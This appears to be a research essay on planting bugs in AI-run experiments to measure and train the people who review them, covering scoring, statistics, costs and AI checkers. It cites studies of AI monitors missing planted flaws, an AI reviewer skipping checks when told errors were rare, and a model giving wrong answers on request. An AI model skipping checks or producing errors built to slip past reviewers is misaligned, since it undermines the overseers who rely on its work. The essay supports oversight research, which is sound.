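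Ruth receives the copy on a Tuesday, along with three real experiments. A four-point improvement seems believable to her. She knows that combining two releases of a dataset can create duplicates, so she opens the log and sees that the script removed 3,500 of them. She also searches for complaints that appear in both the training and test sets, and finds none. She confirms that both methods had the same training data, approves the experiment, and notes that she is 90% confident in its conclusion.

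She has missed the bug, although she suspected the right kind of problem and spent time on it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes similar misses among 36 people who completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some had that evidence and misread it.

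That afternoon, Tom tells Ruth that the experiment contained a planted bug, without saying what it was, and gives her 20 minutes to look again. This second attempt doesn't count towards her score. If she now finds the bug quickly, she has the skill but didn't think to use it. If she still can't find it, she needs to learn something about the method or the data.

Ruth rereads the dataset's description and realises that the script should have removed 5,000 duplicates, not 3,500. She finds two complaints that differ only in a capital letter, and when she leaves out such near-copies, the new method scores only about 70%.

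Tom asks Ruth why she had found the log reassuring. She says she took the figure 3,500 as proof that the step had worked and never asked what the figure should have been. They agree that next time she will write down the number she expects before opening a log. Ruth also remembers pasting the chart into her notes for Thursday's group meeting, and deletes it. A search for copies of the original files might have missed that chart.

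Her next drill should contain a different bug that the same habit would expose, such as a filter that discards too many rows. Another duplicate would mainly test whether she remembers this one.

### Scoring what she found, understood and did

A single mark for "found" or "missed" would hide much of what happened, so the organisers should score three things separately. Detection means that the reviewer pointed to something wrong that the bug had caused. Diagnosis means that she explained the cause correctly. Action means that she withheld approval until someone had fixed the problem. Here is how they might score several responses to the bug that Ruth missed:

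| Reviewer's response | Detection | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without comment | No | No | No |
| Writes "76% looks high" and approves | Yes | No | No |
| Explains that near-copies leaked into the test set, but approves with "minor comments" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withholds approval because she dislikes the choice of baseline | No | No | Yes |
| Explains the leak and withholds approval until a rerun | Yes | Yes | Yes |

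The reviewer who dislikes the baseline stopped a false result by luck, and would probably have stopped a sound experiment too. The reviewer who approved the experiment with "minor comments" fully understood the bug but let it through. She may need a clearer rule about when to refuse approval, and more practice at finding leaks would not help her.

The organisers also need to score reviewers on sound experiments. Hunter and colleagues would pass anyone who reports every planted mistake, so a doctor who rejected all AI advice would pass. They propose to deal with excessive distrust in the debrief, but it is better to measure it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend recording false alarms on cases that independent experts have verified.

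The sound experiments should also be copies, rerun and delivered in the same way as the faulty ones. Otherwise, a reviewer who notices a recent file date or an unfamiliar folder will know that the experiment contains a bug. If a reviewer finds an error that nobody planted in a supposedly sound copy, the organisers should credit her with it and correct the original.

### Live queue or separate test?

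A planted bug in the normal queue shows how a reviewer works when she is busy and expects nothing unusual. In a separate test she knows someone is watching, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test. But a separate test is safer, and everyone can receive the same experiments, which makes scores easier to compare.

Putting a copy in the normal queue keeps most of the realism and keeps the false result out of the real records, but it still takes time away from real reviews. Hunter and colleagues advise using a separate training environment instead when decisions are rushed or irreversible, or when few other safeguards exist. For example, this week's safety experiments are a bad place for a drill if the laboratory will decide tomorrow whether to release a model.

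An announced drill causes less anxiety and is easier to fit around deadlines, but it measures how well people search when they know there is something to find. For measurement, reviewers should know that drills take place but not when. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager secretly choose a safe time, and that some staff be able to suspend drills in an emergency. Reviewers of experiments could also be allowed to suspend drills, but the organisers should record when they do. If reviewers suspend drills whenever they are overloaded, the scores will leave out the weeks when they probably miss the most bugs.

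### Who gets the results, and when?

A reviewer learns most from an explanation of a planted bug while she still remembers what she was thinking. Telling her promptly also keeps her from repeating a false result to colleagues. One reason to wait is that other reviewers may be due to receive the same bug, and she might tell them about it. Another is that she might relax if she thinks this month's drill is over.

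The organisers can avoid most of this conflict by telling the reviewer about each planted bug on the day she submits her review, and leaving the overall scores and the results for sound copies to a summary every few months. They could ask her not to discuss the bug until a given date. If they don't trust her to keep quiet, they can prepare several versions of the bug, though that takes more work.

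Individual scores show who needs help and with what, but each reviewer sees few planted bugs, so luck strongly affects her score. A manager may also be tempted to use the score in her annual appraisal. Team scores are steadier and instead measure how many errors get through the whole process. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this as the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss.

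A good overall score can hide weak reviewers. Suppose an AI checker catches 80 of 100 planted bugs and the reviewers catch 5 of the other 20. The process has caught 85% of the bugs, but the reviewers have caught only a quarter of those the checker missed. Management should therefore see the checker's catch rate and the reviewers' combined catch rate separately. Each reviewer's results could go only to her and whoever trains her.

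### With or without AI checking tools?

If reviewers normally use an AI checker, a test without it won't show how they ordinarily perform. The checker may even determine what gets read. In the study *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One expert remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a problem an AI reviewer had found.

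A drill in which reviewers use an automated checker may show little about their own ability to find errors. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed code with injected problems. When they received an automated review, they kept 89% of the issues it raised and looked mainly at the places it mentioned. They found no more of the serious problems than when they worked without it.

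Good results with the checker can also hide a loss of skill. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that decide how much to spend on practice for their reviewers. The better the checker, the fewer additional errors a skilled reviewer catches while it is working, so the organisation spends less on practice and the reviewer's skill declines.

| AI checker in the simulation | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
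|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from real reviewers. A company might also stop approving experiments until its checker works again. Even so, the simulation shows how a company could see its results improve for years while its reviewers got worse.

So it makes sense to test both ways. Gan and Gan also explain how to tell whether a reviewer makes good use of the checker. In their model, if she and the checker rely on independent evidence, the square of their combined d' is the sum of the squares of their separate d' scores. Suppose her d' is 1.5 on her own and the checker's is 2.0. Together they should reach the square root of 2.25 + 4, or 2.5. If she scores only 2.1 with the checker's help, she may be deferring to it, or they may be noticing the same things. The calculation assumes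 the checker gives a graded score. If it gives only "pass" or "fail", some of the shortfall comes from the missing detail.

Getting both results from one review would take less work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Ruth would write down her verdict, open the AI checker's report and then submit a final verdict. The organisers could see whether the checker helped her, made no difference or led her to drop a correct objection. Committing to a verdict first may make her more careful, so her unaided verdict will be typical of her work only if she does this in every review.

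### Separate schedules for measuring and training

To measure ordinary performance, the organisers should plant few bugs, spread them out unpredictably and keep their difficulty about the same from one period to the next. To train reviewers, they should plant many varied bugs close together, give an explanation after each and make the bugs harder as the reviewer improves.

Hunter and colleagues give the example of an AI system that puts a mistake into one in every thousand emails it drafts for doctors. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would see a planted mistake about every 20 working days. A large hospital could use these mistakes to measure how often its doctors check the drafts, but they would hardly change what any one doctor expects to see. In the visual search experiments, people kept missing many targets that appeared in 1% or 2% of pictures.

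A research group could put an occasional copy in each reviewer's queue for measurement, and hold a training session every few months in which about half of the experiments are faulty. It shouldn't measure reviewers right after a session, because people who have just seen many bugs are temporarily more willing to report one. A test some weeks later, with bugs they haven't seen, would better show what they learned. The best interval is unknown.

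US nuclear regulators already set separate requirements for practice and testing. As Gan and Gan explain, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep her licence active. If she falls short, she must complete 40 hours under supervision before she resumes. She also takes the annual operating test, however many shifts she has worked. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI systems' work, requiring both a minimum amount of checking without AI help and a periodic test.

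### Who should write the bugs?

A person who knows the experiment well can write convincing bugs, but it takes her a long time, and in a small group she may be one of the few people qualified to review the experiment. An AI system can write dozens in an afternoon. When Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user, it gave a wrong answer and a short explanation for a medical exam question it usually answered correctly.

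Their example also shows the method's weakness, since the model could usually have given the right answer and gave a wrong one because it was asked to. Bugs written on request may be mainly of kinds the model can recognise, and an AI checker built on the same model may catch them easily. A drill with such bugs would make the checker look better than it is and give reviewers no practice on the errors it misses.

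*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives some idea of how uneven AI checkers can be. Claude found all five textbook bugs in a set of short functions, every time. In another set, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as how insurers divide up a yearly premium. Models found between none and all of those bugs, depending on the field and the model family. Five functions per set are too few for precise estimates, and the experiments didn't test whether models are especially good at finding bugs they wrote themselves.

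Larger tests also found big differences between checkers. The worst system Litvak tested caught 30 of his 100 planted errors, less than half as many as the best. Zubeldia and colleagues found that two openly available AI reviewers designed for machine-learning papers caught fewer than 3% of the errors planted in such papers. Trying out planted bugs on an AI checker is therefore informative only if the group actually uses that checker.

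Bugs that people write have a different weakness, because a person who plants the mistakes she would make herself may produce drills that are too easy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to make errors unlike those people make, which reviewers may struggle to identify. It adds that training an AI system on human approval favours work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people overlook. The paper argues for these claims but does not measure them.

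The best source of errors to plant is therefore the group's own collection of accidental AI errors. An AI system, preferably from a different family than the checker, can adapt these errors to new experiments. A person should then check the adapted errors and choose which to use. The organisers can also have an outside specialist re-examine a few approved experiments each year, to add errors that all the group's reviewers missed.

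## How many planted bugs are needed, and what do they cost?

An organiser needs about 120 planted bugs before training and another 120 after it to show reliably that the training has raised a reviewer's hit rate from 70% to 85%. One researcher would take more than 20 years to encounter that many in ordinary work, though a team could do so in about two years. The exercise mainly takes people's time, several hours per bug, and it is unclear how many more natural bugs reviewers would catch as a result.

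### How much can 20 bugs tell you?

If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted bugs, her hit rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. A reviewer who normally finds half of all bugs would find 14 or more out of 20 about 6% of the time, and one who normally finds 85% would find 14 or fewer about 7% of the time. So this score isn't enough to tell a mediocre reviewer from a very good one.

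These limits come from the Wilson method. The simpler Wald method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 50% to 90% here but is badly wrong near 0% and 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that it gives an interval of zero width when a sample contains no cases of the thing being counted. It would also give zero width for a reviewer who found all 20 bugs, as if she were certain to find every bug in future, whereas her Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. A good shortcut is to add two to the number of bugs found and two to the number missed, then use the Wald method. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) recommends an adjustment of this kind, especially for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.

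Comparing two hit rates takes many more bugs than estimating a single rate. The table shows how many bugs an organiser needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

| Hit rate rises from 70% to | Bugs needed before, and again after |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1,250 |
| 80% | 290 |
| 85% | 120 |
| 90% | 60 |

A researcher who reviews 100 experiments a year, a tenth of them with planted bugs, would need ten years to see 100 bugs. It would take 24 years to show that her detection rate had risen from 70% to 85%. By contrast, the airport screeners that Buser and colleagues studied saw an average of 345 projections in half a year, enough for a reliability of 0.8, the usual minimum for decisions about individuals.

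### Making the most of a few bugs

The easiest solution is to measure the team instead of the person. Twelve reviewers who each get ten planted bugs a year produce 120 results, enough to compare one year with the next. But the AI systems that run the experiments will also change in that time, and so will their mistakes. It would be safer to split the team at random, train one half first and compare the halves over the same two years.

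Giving all 12 reviewers the same ten bugs saves a lot of preparation, but the 120 results depend heavily on which ten bugs the organiser chose. Suppose the hit rate averages 70% and varies between bugs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The margin of error for the team's hit rate is about 8 points with 120 different bugs, but about 14 points with ten bugs used 12 times each.

When comparing two groups, however, it helps to give both the same bugs, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. Zubeldia and colleagues did this with AI reviewers. On 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers, their system found 71% and GPT-5.5 found 61%, a statistically significant difference. If each system had received a separate set of errors, the same difference would have fallen just short of significance. On 180 errors in machine-learning papers, the two systems found 77% and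 81%, respectively, and the difference was not significant even in the paired comparison.

Another option is to test reviewers on short items outside the normal queue, such as a script and a log that take 20 minutes to check. A test with 120 faulty items and 120 sound ones would take 80 hours, which is too much for one person but under seven hours each for a team of 12. However, reviewers know they are being tested, and Neuman and colleagues cite research showing that announced tests in forensic laboratories also tend to be too easy. A short excerpt also makes the task easier because the reviewer no longer has to decide which of 40 files to open.

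Individual scores become less misleading if a statistical model combines them with the team's results. Suppose reviewers' true hit rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 bugs each, luck adds roughly another 10 points, so about half of the variance in scores reflects real differences. The model therefore moves every score halfway towards the average, so a reviewer who found 18 of 20 gets an estimate of 80% rather than 90%. With only five bugs each, about a fifth of the variance is real, and someone who found all five gets an estimate of 76%. This stops a manager from overreacting to a lucky month, but it also makes an unusually weak reviewer look closer to average than she is. The model also requires an estimate of how much reviewers really differ, which is hard to get from a small team.

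Knowing how hard each bug is to find also helps. Missing a bug that 90% of people find is stronger evidence of a problem than missing one that only 30% find. Bugs of medium difficulty are the most useful for comparing people. In the standard model for such tests, the information from one bug is proportional to the chance of finding it times the chance of missing it, so a bug with a 50% chance of being found gives nearly three times as much information as one with a 90% chance. But someone has to measure the difficulty first. If 30 people try a bug and 15 find it, the 95% interval for its hit rate is still 33% to 67%, and few research groups have 30 reviewers to spare.

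### A cost formula and an invented example

The cost of a year's drills, in hours, is roughly

n × (P + R + D) + F × A + n × e × L

Here n is the number of planted bugs. For each bug, P is the hours spent preparing and removing it, R is the hours spent reviewing it, and D is the hours spent debriefing the reviewer. F is the number of extra false alarms on sound experiments, and A is the time spent resolving each one. The last term covers bugs that escape into real work, where e is the chance that a bug escapes and L is the hours lost if it does.

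In this example with invented figures, a group reviews 400 experiments a year, of which 20 contain planted bugs, 20 contain natural ones and 360 contain none. Each planted bug takes three hours to prepare and remove, two to review and one to debrief, so 20 of them take 120 hours. Planted bugs also make reviewers readier to object, which raises their false alarm rate from 10% to 15%. That adds 18 false alarms among the 360 bug-free experiments. At three hours each, these take 54 hours, which brings the total to 174 hours.

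Suppose the reviewers' hit rate for natural bugs rises from 60% to 70%. They catch 14 of the 20 instead of 12, and the group spends 87 hours for each extra bug caught. The drills are worthwhile if the group loses more than 87 hours on average to a missed bug, which is plausible if other people build on its results. If the hit rate doesn't rise, the group has spent 174 hours on a measurement, and with 20 bugs the whole team's hit rate would have the same wide interval as the reviewer's above.

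The group could not tell from its natural bugs which of these had happened. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 360 natural bugs with drills and 360 without, or 18 years of each. So the group has to decide whether to run drills based on evidence from elsewhere, or on how useful the measurement is by itself.

The 174 hours don't include work wasted when a planted bug escapes. If one in 200 escapes and wastes 400 hours of other people's work, the expected loss is 40 hours a year, and finding each extra natural bug takes 107 hours rather than 87. The total also leaves out any time reviewers may add once they know that any experiment could be a test. An extra 15 minutes on each of the 380 real experiments would add 95 hours, though that care may be what helps them find more bugs.

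The result depends most on how common natural bugs are. If there were 100 natural bugs instead of 20, a ten-point rise in the detection rate would mean reviewers caught ten more of them, at about 16 hours each. But reviewers who already see that many bugs would probably gain less from drills.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI reviewer. When researchers told the model that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true rate, it looked something up in every review. In the experiment's notional minutes, skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft but added 135 later, because each missed defect added 600. Skipping would have saved time overall only if each missed defect added less than about 95 minutes.

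### What have other organisations paid?

Houston's forensic laboratory has published the most detailed costs. The supplies that Hundl and colleagues list for its disguised cases from 2015 to 2018 cost about $71,000, or $73 for each of the 973 cases submitted. Blood samples accounted for nearly $62,000. The firearms cases cost nothing because staff fired guns that the laboratory already had or that the police were about to destroy. In 2018, the supplies cost about $30,000, close to the $28,000 the laboratory spent on ordinary announced tests.

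Staff time matters more for a research group, since bugs need no supplies. Hundl and colleagues don't report staff costs, but they suggest such a programme needs at least two full-time people. At the laboratory's target of about 71 disguised cases a month, two people each working 1,800 hours a year would have about four hours per case. That time covers preparation, submission and record-keeping, but not the analysts' own work. The invented example's three hours for preparing and removing a bug may therefore be too low.

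Starting a programme is expensive too. Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues followed one organisation as it chose and bought a phishing simulation, and report in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (2023) that this took at least €50,000 worth of staff time. The work included checking whether employees would accept the simulation and preparing the technical systems to run it. A group that plants its own bugs avoids the purchase but still has to agree terms with reviewers and set up separate storage.

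Small amounts of time per person can also add up. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports that the annual security course at UC San Diego Health took each employee 35–40 minutes. If all 19,500 employees in the trial took it, they spent more than 11,000 hours a year on a course that made no clear difference to who fell for a fake email.

Reviewing AI-run research can take far longer than the two hours in the example. When Kirgis and colleagues asked the original researchers to grade the AI agents' papers, each review took days, which is partly why the study covered only two papers. At 16 hours per review, a planted bug would take 20 hours, and each extra natural bug in the example would take 227 hours. A group with such large experiments would do better to plant bugs in small, self-contained parts of them.

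### What else could the same hours buy?

The obvious alternative to drills is a second reviewer. In the example, without drills, the first reviewers catch 12 of the 20 natural bugs and raise 36 false alarms, so they approve 332 experiments straight away, including 8 with bugs. Suppose a second reviewer checks a random sample of these 332. She is as good as the first reviewers and makes mistakes independently of them. Like them, she spends two hours on each experiment and raises false alarms at the usual rate.

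| Use of 174 hours | Experiments covered | Extra natural bugs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Drills, if the hit rate rises to 70% | 20 planted bugs | 2 |
| Drills, if the hit rate stays at 60% | 20 planted bugs | 0 |
| Second reviewer | 76 | about 1 |
| In-depth audit (6 hours each) | 29 | at most 0.7 |
| Independent rerun (20 hours each) | 9 | at most 0.2 |

The second reviewer is a safer choice than it looks from the table, because her catches don't depend on anyone learning from a drill. If the group can pick out experiments that are twice as likely as average to contain a missed bug, such as those with surprisingly good results, she will find about two missed bugs, as many as the drills help reviewers catch at best. But she will find fewer if she tends to overlook the same things as the first reviewer.

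An independent rerun, where someone rebuilds the experiment from its description, is poor value for experiments chosen at random. It makes more sense for the few results that a major decision depends on, because it can reveal errors that are very hard to see in the code. AI agents could make reruns much cheaper. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did all the engineering without human help. But an agent might repeat the original system's mistake, and someone would still have to work out why two results differed.

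Audits of approved experiments catch few bugs per hour, but they show which natural errors get past the reviewers, which planted bugs can't do. Studying natural errors that come to light later takes less work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues for companies to record how much human and automated review each defect had received, how serious it was and how long it took to surface. At eight hours per defect, 174 hours would cover about 22 defects. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the results arrive late and leave out defects that nobody discovers.

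Bodkin and colleagues would spend the time checking whether people understand their own work. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, and the people responsible would have to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop work on it until they could. These audits wouldn't measure how many bugs a reviewer catches, but if reviewers miss bugs because they don't understand the experiments, audits would address the cause more directly than drills would.

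### Do cheap AI tools change the sum?

AI has made bugs cheap to write. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) produced 50,137 bugs in 128 Python projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time. *BugGen* (Jasper, 2025) reports a system that puts 17.7 working bugs an hour into hardware designs, over five times an expert's typical rate by hand. The price depends on the method, and those compared in *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) use between about 4,500 and 2.3 million tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) per bug.

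Many of these bugs would be useless in a drill. Yang and colleagues kept a bug only if it made at least one of the project's existing tests fail, so the tests would normally catch it before a human reviewer saw it. Half of the candidates broke no test. Some of those were harmless, but others may have been silent errors in code that the tests didn't cover, which are the right kind of bug for a drill. Someone would have to check them to find out.

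Even if AI helps write the bugs, people still have to check that each bug matters, review the experiment, discuss it afterwards and deal with false alarms. In the invented example, if AI cuts preparation from three hours to one, the total time for the drills falls from 174 hours to 134, and the time per extra natural bug found falls from 87 hours to 67.

AI checkers could change this calculation much more. The best one Litvak tested caught 71 of his 100 planted errors at about $0.30 per paper. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 270 reviews of proposed code changes cost $23.30 with Claude Opus 5.5, or about 9 cents each, and $1.23 with the smaller Haiku 5.5. At these prices, checking 400 experiments would cost between $2 and $120, less than paying a researcher for a few hours.

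But people have to read what the checker writes. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, and he did not measure how many were right. At that rate, a person who spent three minutes on each comment would need about 1,000 hours to read the comments on 400 experiments. Ordinary experiments might get fewer comments than papers with ten planted errors, but reading the comments could still easily take longer than the drills.

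Suppose the checker catches 16 of the 20 natural bugs before anyone reviews the experiments. Only four are left for the reviewers, so raising their hit rate by ten percentage points catches 0.4 more bugs a year, at over 400 hours per additional bug. But a reviewer who sees a natural bug only once in a hundred experiments is more likely to miss it, so drills might help her more than they would without the checker. Planted bugs would also become the only quick way to find out whether the reviewers were still catching anything.

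The group might instead decide that human review is no longer worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* recommends supporting that decision with about 3/q clean audits in a row, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If q is 1%, that means 300 random audits, which would all come back clean only about 5% of the time if 1% of experiments were faulty. At six hours each, they would take 1,800 hours, as much time as ten years of the drills.
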